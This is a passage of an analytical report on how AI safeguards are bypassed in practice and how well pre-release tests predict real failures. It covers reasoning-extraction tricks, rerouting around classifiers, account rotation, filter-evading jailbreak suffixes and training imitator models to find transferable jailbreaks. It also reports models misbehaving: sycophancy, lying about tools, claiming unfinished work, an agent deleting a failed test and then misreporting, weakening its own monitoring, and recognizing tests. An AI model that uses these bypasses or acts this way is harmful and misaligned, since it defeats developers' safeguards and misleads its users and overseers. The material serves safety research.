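The clearest technical bypasses in the Anthropic report come from companies that wanted to copy Claude. They wanted its reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, which Anthropic hides or summarizes. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved references to the hidden reasoning and got Claude to expand them in new sessions. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

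These companies had skilled staff, and they could use a successful method again and again. Suppose it costs $c_f$ to find a method, each success is worth $b$, and the attacker expects to use it $N$ times. If each use costs almost nothing, the search pays when

$$N\,s_f\,b > c_f.$$

A fraudster who needs one script has a small $N$. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, so even an expensive search would have cost very little per exchange. By this reasoning, the first outsiders to adopt automated search will be those who can reuse or resell what they find.

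Technical methods also appear more or less common depending on whether one counts exchanges or actors. Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges in total to distillation campaigns by five companies, over periods of about two weeks to three months. Distillation accounts for far more exchanges than the dating-app fraud, which was itself large, but for only a small share of the actors in the report. Neither count measures harm, and many of the exchanges contained ordinary coding tasks.

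A broader sample of hackers doesn't show how many needed a bypass. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for violating its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. A law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that the most common use was writing malware and other offensive tools, by 67.3% of the accounts (about 560). The analysis sorts behavior by known attack tactics, so its categories describe what the attackers did to their victims rather than how they got Claude to cooperate.

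### Earlier incident collections and Microsoft's tests

Earlier public incident records show a similar pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no gradient attacks. *Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 taxonomy by Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is based on about 200 media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited the systems' existing capabilities, for example to make fake images or voices, rather than attacking the systems themselves.

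That leaves roughly one case in ten for all attacks on AI systems, of which jailbreaks are only one kind. But the figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people bypass safeguards, because journalists can see a fake video but rarely see the prompts behind it. Some image and voice tools also had few safeguards to bypass, so the figure may not apply to chatbots that refuse many requests.

In January 2025, Microsoft's red team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. One lesson was that an attacker doesn't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. The team also recommended automation to cover more risks. Because these were authorized testers, their experience is evidence that simple methods succeed, but not that criminals choose them. It therefore bears on $s_f$ in the risk formula, but not on $a_f$.

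### Automated search among attackers

Attackers now automate much of their work. CyberInsider, summarizing Google's findings for the third quarter of 2026, describes a criminal who used AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously.

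Most of this automation targets victims rather than the model's safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether exploits worked. A large number of automated prompts therefore doesn't by itself show that someone is looking for a jailbreak.

A Russian espionage group in the Anthropic report ran something very close to an evolutionary search, but its target was security software. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents altered the malware, rebuilt it and tested it again, until no product detected it. Attackers will build such a loop when they get quick feedback and have a reason to repeat the process.

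The best evidence of a search against a model's own safeguards again comes from distillation. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but even a success rate of one in a thousand would have given the laboratory at least 12 working techniques. It then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

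This experiment had many candidate techniques, a test of success and a rule for choosing among them. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or a model wrote the candidates, or whether the laboratory revised the successful ones and tried again, so it may have been a single large trial rather than a repeated search like PAIR. Even so, an outsider tested techniques in bulk on a deployed model and then used the ones that worked. The failures it found were therefore representative of real use in the most direct sense.

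A developer's own search might still have missed them, because a search that scores replies only for bomb-making instructions would not pick out prompts that expose hidden reasoning. To anticipate this campaign, the developer would have had to include extraction among the harms it searched for.

The Anthropic report describes no tool that automatically rewrites refused requests until Claude accepts them. One operator ran a platform for life scientists, including virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. After Claude's biology classifier blocked some of the platform's requests, the operator instead added a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Later, the operator wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude.

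This is displacement between companies. A developer that measures coverage only on its own product would count the blocked requests as harm prevented, even if the researchers got equally good help elsewhere.

When users get around a safeguard by switching to a weaker model, they get less help and can do less damage. Another researcher, planning bird flu experiments, used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mainly with clerical tasks, data analysis and planning.

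Services that sell access could spread the cost of a search over many customers, because one reliable method is enough to serve them all. This gives a service more reason to pay for a search than any one of its customers has. Google describes an underground market for jailbreaks and names one such service, Xanthorox, that claims to be independent.

Attackers also automate account creation, which makes searching easier. Google reports pipelines that register accounts and rotate through them to get around usage limits. In a disinformation operation in Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500.

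Extra accounts weaken monitoring that would have hampered ContextualJailbreak, which needed more than ten attempts for many of its successes. If a developer closed each account after ten attempts, an attacker with ten accounts that the developer couldn't link could still make 100 attempts, and could continue the same search from one account to the next by keeping its history on their own computer. Limits on queries therefore depend on recognizing that several accounts belong to the same person.

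### Who ends up in the record

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel activity it has found, so its report is a poor guide to how often people use each method. This selection should overrepresent unusual techniques, so the scarcity of optimized jailbreaks in the report is some evidence that they are rare in ordinary misuse. But companies also have good reason to omit details of a bypass that still works, and Anthropic says it included only a small sample of the extraction techniques it saw.

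The more serious problem is that a company can describe only the misuse it detects. Suppose 10% of misusers rely on optimized jailbreaks, and the developer catches 1% of them but 50% of everyone else. Optimized jailbreaks would then account for

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.01}{0.10 \times 0.01 + 0.90 \times 0.50} \approx 0.2\%$$

of the cases it catches. Anthropic's report contains 44 cases, counting each distilling company once. Even if they were a random sample of detected misuse, the chance of seeing at least one optimized jailbreak would be only about 9%.

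Those detection rates are invented, and the real difference might go the other way. Someone who searches for attacks directly on a deployed model sends many failed requests, which makes detection more likely. An attacker can avoid this by developing the attack on an open-weight model and sending only the finished prompt to the deployed one.

The Talos logs have a different bias because Talos got them through attackers being careless with their own computers, not through a developer noticing the misuse. A jailbreak that fooled every filter would still appear in the logs if the attacker had pasted it into a coding assistant. The lack of sophisticated encoding in the logs is therefore stronger evidence than its absence from a developer's report.

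Careful attackers may use better methods than those who left their logs exposed, but Biasini describes some advanced users in the exposed collection who got models to produce complex tools. The article doesn't give the total number of attackers, so we can't use the logs to set a useful upper limit on how many people use optimized attacks. The logs also come from coding assistants, so they are better evidence about hacking than about fraud by chat or requests for dangerous biology.

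Anthropic and Talos selected cases differently, but both found many attackers who claimed to have permission, assigned the model a role, split requests into harmless-looking fragments or used no bypass at all. These approaches were probably common among people who misused models in 2026. The evidence doesn't establish their exact shares, and it is much weaker on how rare optimized attacks were.

It also comes mostly from models on which simple methods still worked. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker protections.

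## Failure rates in ordinary use, and how well tests predict them

Threat reports and exposed logs cover people who set out to misuse a model. Most users don't intend misuse, but models fail them too. Records of ordinary use show how often this happens, and developers can check their tests against these records.

### A failure that needed no attack

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. Without any jailbreaking, it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

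In a postmortem that May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's test results before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

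Automated search might have caught this failure if someone had thought to look for flattery, but a search for jailbreaks would not have. Early users' approval was a poor guide because people often like being agreed with.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation estimates a new model's failure rates before release by having it regenerate replies to real past conversations, so the developer doesn't need to list every possible failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses this method.

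The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after that message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already on the list, a language model with fixed grading instructions checks every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often that misbehavior will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

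If $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are the conversations drawn, $X$ is the new model and $J_c$ is the grader for failure $c$, the forecast is

$$\hat r_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_c\big(X(h_i)\big).$$

This is essentially the formula for an attack success rate, except that the inputs are a random sample of what people typed, so common kinds of requests affect the rate more than rare ones.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. The results therefore cover ordinary chat much better than the coding assistants that many attackers in the Talos logs used.

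### How good the forecasts were

The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies might be forecast as 15 or just under 7. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the actual rates, all per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
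|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it had indicated in its reasoning were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
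| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall sharply, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

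Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and much less to changes in what people asked. They separated the two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

On average, though, the simulation scored no better than assuming that failure rates would not change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. These included 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but only 3 of the other 9. A developer would most like to know about the large changes, but can't tell in advance which failures will change.

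The team also filed some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release. It had filed a first set beforehand, then improved its software and filed new ones before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Replaying fixed messages also limits what a simulation can show about deliberate misuse. The messages include people's attempts to misuse the old model, but the replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how those people would respond if the new model refused. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement. This is reassuring about average failure rates, but less so about the few users who keep trying after a refusal.

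### Why harder prompts predicted less well

The study compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test suite that OpenAI uses in launch decisions. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the suite.

Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the suite. Three of the suite's six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the suite's extremism prompts, so the suite could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the suite 7 times out of 10. With so few cases, the size of the simulation's advantage is uncertain.

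The prompts in the suite that did worse in the comparison came from real users, not an optimizer. OpenAI had selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison therefore does not directly test failures found by automated search, but it is relevant to them because they are also selected for making a model misbehave.

The choice of prompts alone can make a test wrong about whether failures rose or fell from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the suite's prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted a fall. The same reversal happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

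This can easily happen if hard prompts are rare. Suppose that prompts like those in the suite make up one in 10,000 messages. If their failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, that would add about 0.2 failures per 100,000 replies, and a small improvement on all other messages would more than offset it.

Search-found failures are even further from ordinary traffic, since users may never have typed the inputs that cause them. There is little reason to expect success rates on those inputs to predict failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that older models' scores on jailbreaks written by attacker models are not representative of performance on real traffic.

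A search has two advantages over a fixed suite. A developer can rerun it against each new model, whereas a suite keeps testing for what broke older models. A search can also look for failures that the suite has no working examples of, as with extremism here. These advantages help in finding weaknesses, but they don't make a search good at estimating how often failures occur.

Selected failures can also help developers fix a model even if they are a poor guide to how often it will fail. After pausing internal use of a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI built adversarial tests from the incidents it had seen and found that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in production. This result is encouraging about realistic failures in particular, because the tests started from real incidents.

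### How much of ordinary traffic is harmful

Most of the failures that Williams and colleagues counted in real use were unrelated to crime. For GPT-5.4, their rates for eleven kinds of forbidden content add up to about 312 per 100,000 replies (0.3%), of which help with violent or nonviolent wrongdoing accounts for only 27. Their rates for eight ways of misleading or stalling the user, such as inventing facts or asking for needless confirmation, add up to about 1,130 per 100,000 (1.1%). These sums count a reply twice if two graders flagged it.

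Help with wrongdoing therefore made up about 2% of everything flagged, although the standard request lists for jailbreak searches consist largely of requests for such help. Risk also depends on how much harm each failure does. If a reply that helps with wrongdoing does more than about 41 times as much harm as one that misleads the user, the 27 replies of the first kind do more total harm than the 1,130 of the second.

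The figure of 27 is also probably too low, because a grader has no reason to flag help with a harmful project that the user described as ordinary software work.

The share of requests that are harmful is harder to establish than the share of replies that fail. The same 27 failures could come from 270 harmful requests if the model refused 90% of them, or from 2,700 if it refused 99%. Harmful requests would make up 0.3% of messages in the first case and 2.7% in the second.

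Public chat logs don't reliably show how common attempted jailbreaks are. Creo and colleagues' figure of about 5% depends on a toxicity rule that is a poor guide to intent, so the true share could be higher or lower. It probably also varies a good deal between products.

### Old public chats and a synthetic auditor

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, then graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure and compared the failure rates with those in real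 use.

Although the conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts distinguished common failures from rare ones, across rates that ranged over four orders of magnitude. They were not very precise: 95% of them were off by a factor of at most about 11, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean anything from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The forecasts also gave some indication of which models were most prone to a given failure, with an average rank correlation of 0.57.

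For six kinds of failure connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user's only message was a greeting, so the models had little chance to misreport a long task.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared replayed chats with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. In Petri, one model holds long conversations with the target, trying to bring out serious problems such as deception, help with misuse, resistance to oversight and attempts at self-preservation. Its scenarios are entirely synthetic, so its results should be more likely than those of other tests to differ from a sample of everyday chat.

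Fifteen models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a fixed list of failures. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. Their WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Moving one model by two places would make the rankings identical.

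One of Sheahan and Carroll's two explanations is that models may differ in a general tendency to behave well, which affects both everyday chats and the high-stakes situations that Petri generates. If so, a developer could learn something about serious misconduct from ordinary conversations, and failures found in synthetic scenarios would share a cause with those in everyday chats.

The second explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on ordinary faults, even though its scenarios are about serious ones. A model can lose points in a sabotage scenario because it is too compliant, handles uncertainty badly or follows instructions unreliably. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about rare, severe misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with a Petri score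 based only on the most severe failures would help to find out.

The agreement may also partly reflect progress over time. Both measures improve with newer models, and if newer models do better on nearly everything, two tests with little else in common could produce similar rankings. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored other OpenAI models. Switching to a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge also came from OpenAI.

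Even if the rankings matched perfectly, the individual failures might not. Petri might correctly identify the worst of 11 models through conversations no user would ever have. That would help someone choose a model, but a developer deciding which failure to patch first would still need to know which failures occur in use.

### Agents at work, and models that recognize a test

Agents are harder to study because their failures depend on files, tools and long sequences of actions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from internal work at Transluce, a research organization. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

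In the public data, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening the review or monitoring of its work without permission, and 1.8% included a severe case of overselling its results. At Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Both datasets came from real use, so a failure rate measured in one group of users may not apply to another. The two groups may have differed in their models, their tasks or how closely they supervised the agents.

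Replaying agents' work before release is also more difficult. The new model needs realistic responses from its tools, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

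Realism matters because models often recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for replayed conversations. A prompt found by automated search that ends in gibberish would presumably also look like a test.

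Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, which is that models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

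Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its performance if that purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if not. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary use. Some failures that developers find in artificial settings may therefore result from the setting, and fixing them would do little for users.

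In a newer simulation, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. It is therefore hard to rule out that Astra was flagged less often because it recognized the test more often.

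When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so test awareness is less likely to explain the improvement. It still could, because OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and so might recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Replaying conversations can measure only failures common enough to appear in the sample. In these experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but it would occur regularly in a service with enough users.

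In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from smaller samples. Their method relies on variation in a model's replies to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a refusal nearly every time may still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can measure this probability even if every reply so far has been safe, for example by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence.

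The forecast uses the prompts with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, roughly what the worst of $n$ prompts will reach. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta},$$

and they estimate the constants $C$ and $\beta$ from the ten highest values in the test sample. Suppose that the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the top prompt in 1,000 has one of 1%. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts should reach about 4.6% and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

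Failures that are unlikely on any one prompt can also become likely across many prompts. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, no single prompt would look like a working jailbreak, but the chance of at least one harmful reply is over 99%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts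 instead of only the top ones.

These forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. In the misuse experiment, a language model wrote the prompts under a particular instruction, so the results show how often similar attacks would eventually succeed. People might ask in other ways. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix of prompts changes, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

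They also compare their approach with optimization. A search can find a behavior that is too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss a common one by changing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck on a mediocre solution. GCG's suffixes are an example of the first error, since practically no user would type one by accident. But if people start pasting a published suffix, the mix of prompts changes and the forecast no longer holds, so a developer worried about this also needs the search.

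Later work makes the probabilities themselves cheaper to measure. A tester who samples replies directly would need about three million of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output even once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way around this that uses importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version $U$ of the model $L$ by altering its internal activity as it runs, so that harmful replies become common. They sample from $U$ and correct for the change by weighting each harmful reply by how much less likely $L$ was to write it:

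$$P_L(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim U(x)}\!\left[B(o)\,\frac{p_L(o \mid x)}{p_U(o \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $o$ is a reply, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate gives the probability of a harmful reply once somebody has sent the prompt, so a developer could use it to compare the risk per attempt of a prompt found by search with that of a real user's message. The developer would still need usage records to know how often people send either one.

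## Search-found and human-written attacks measured side by side

Only usage records can show how often people try an attack. Researchers can test whether search-found attacks resemble human-written ones in other ways by running both against the same models in a laboratory. They have compared the attacks' wording, the weaknesses they exploit, the quality of the answers they produce, and how well they get past filters.

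### Wording

The usual way to detect gibberish such as GCG's suffixes is to measure perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for surprising text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used a simple version that needs no neural network. An N-gram is a run of $N$ tokens, and their filter looks at runs of two. It estimates the probability that token $w$ follows token $v$ from how often each occurs in a large body of text:

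$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{C(v, w)}{C(v)}.$$

Here $C(v)$ is the number of times $v$ occurs, and $C(v,w)$ is the number of times $w$ comes right after it. The team counted pairs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. They added one to every pair's count so that an unseen pair wouldn't have a probability of zero. The perplexity of a stretch of $W$ tokens is then

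$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{\frac{1}{W-1}}.$$

Suppose "cat" follows "the" one time in 100 and "sat" follows "cat" one time in 25. "The cat sat" then has a perplexity of $\sqrt{100 \times 25} = 50$. Replacing "sat" with a word that follows "cat" one time in a million raises the perplexity to 10,000.

The filter checks every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt and rejects the prompt if any stretch has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of normal text. The limit is lenient enough that several rare pairs of tokens have to occur close together to trigger the filter. Eight tokens make seven pairs, and if six of them have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh 1 in a trillion, the perplexity is still only about 2,700.

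Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests. Two of the attacks are new to this report. Random search puts the request into a ready-made template and improves a suffix by trial and error, without using gradients, and BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time. The team first applied the filter to the original attacks, then made each attack adaptive by re-optimizing it against the filter. The table shows average success rates.

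| Attack | No filter | Original attack, with filter | Adaptive attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter blocked nearly all random search and GCG attacks, but both methods regained most of their success once they had to search for prompts that passed the filter. Random search remained by far the strongest attack, and GCG still did better on average than the methods designed to write readable text.

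Optimized attacks are therefore not always gibberish of the kind GCG originally produced, but the new suffixes aren't normal English either. In one published example, most of the words are common but don't form a sentence. Random search against one Llama 2 model made the text only ordinary enough to pass the filter, lowering the median perplexity from about 12 million to about 36,000, just under its limit.

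Random search also needed only about 50% more computation to evade the filter on 50 requests to the same model, though its success rate fell from 90% to 62%. A stricter limit, which let through 95% of normal text, kept the success rate to around 25% but would also reject more harmless prompts. Even the lenient limit works badly in some languages. The filter rejected 29% of the HarmBench requests in German translation and 69% in Finnish because of their wording, compared with 0.3% in English.

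This comparison includes no prompts from real users, and a suffix that passes the perplexity filter may still be text that no person would type. The plain sentences in the Cisco Talos logs would easily pass such a filter, though it would stop people who paste an old suffix they found online. But if a developer trains a filter on the first suffixes a search produces, anyone who can rerun the search will probably come back with different text.

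### Shared weaknesses

If two attacks with different wording exploit the same weakness, one patch can stop both. One clue to whether they do is how often each attack works on models it wasn't made for, since a prompt that exploits a widespread weakness would transfer more often than one that exploits a quirk of its target.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, on 20 open models from three families. They scored ten replies from each model to each prompt by how helpful and harmful the replies were, and used the average as the prompt's strength against that model.

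They also measured how similarly the models represent harmless text. For each of 10,000 ordinary prompts, they found the 100 other prompts whose internal representations in a given model were closest to it. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the complete sets of such neighbor pairs for two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

Two models that agree on 50 of the 100 neighbors of every prompt have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33.

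The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. To test whether similarity causes transfer, the team trained three models to imitate three others' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one case, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing 59 of 100 neighbors instead of 44. In all three cases, jailbreaks strong against the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated, although the imitator had not been trained on that model's answers to harmful requests.

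This is good evidence that jailbreaks can exploit something more general than a gap in one company's safety training. It also suggests that someone could attack a monitored product by training an imitator on innocent exchanges and searching for jailbreaks against the imitator instead. But Angell and colleagues compared the same prompt on different models, so their results don't show whether different prompts exploit the same weakness in one model. The evidence on that question is mixed.

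Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found signs of a common weakness. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt, for harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. For jailbreak type $j$, the average difference over a set $D$ of requests gives what they call a jailbreak vector:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(a_{\text{jailbreak}}(x) - a_{\text{plain}}(x)\big).$$

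They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it answered prompts that had previously broken it, including GCG suffixes and handwritten role-play. The vector taken from GCG suffixes stopped every jailbreak of every type on the three models where they tested it. The vector from AIM, a handwritten prompt that has the model play an amoral character, left at most about 4% of jailbreaks working on average on each of the four models in the study. A random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71% working, so noise can't explain the effect.

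This is the most direct evidence that gibberish and handwritten jailbreaks share a cause, but the step they share may come late in the process. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing. If the vectors mainly capture that end state, subtracting one would restore the refusal regardless of how the prompt had prevented it.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used a different test and came to the opposite conclusion, that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. On methods seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models and over 80% for three of them. When the team held out one of the ten most successful methods from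 training, accuracy on it averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better to held-out methods on a Mistral model with little safety training.

Both results could be right. Jailbreaks might reach the same result through different processes inside the model, so that a probe trained on some of these processes fails on another, while an intervention at the final stage blocks them all. If so, a patch that strengthens the final decision to refuse would cover many forms of attack, but one that teaches the model to recognize a particular kind of role-play would cover only that form. Neither study tests this explanation.

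Two more papers also leave the question open. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found a clear separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts inside a range of models. A classifier could use this separation, but it doesn't imply a common cause, since different jailbreaks might be unusual in different ways. In *TERM* (2026), maps of one Llama model's internal space show families of jailbreaks spread over several regions, some close to harmless prompts. The paper treats these maps as illustrations, not measurements.

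Ball and colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and Kirch and colleagues used models with no more than about 8 billion. The handwritten jailbreaks in both studies resemble the templates people shared online in 2023. Neither study provides much evidence about people who describe a harmful project as ordinary software work, since their requests may contain no jailbreak.

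### Quality of the answers

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. This is hard to check on truly dangerous requests, because few people can judge a bomb design and nobody knows how good the answer would have been without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to decline math or biology questions. They also rewrote math problems to be about bombs and other alarming subjects, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training.

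The team then jailbroke the models and graded the answers. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's normal accuracy and $A_{\text{jail}}$ its accuracy on the questions it answers under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}.$$

A model that normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken pays a tax of 50%.

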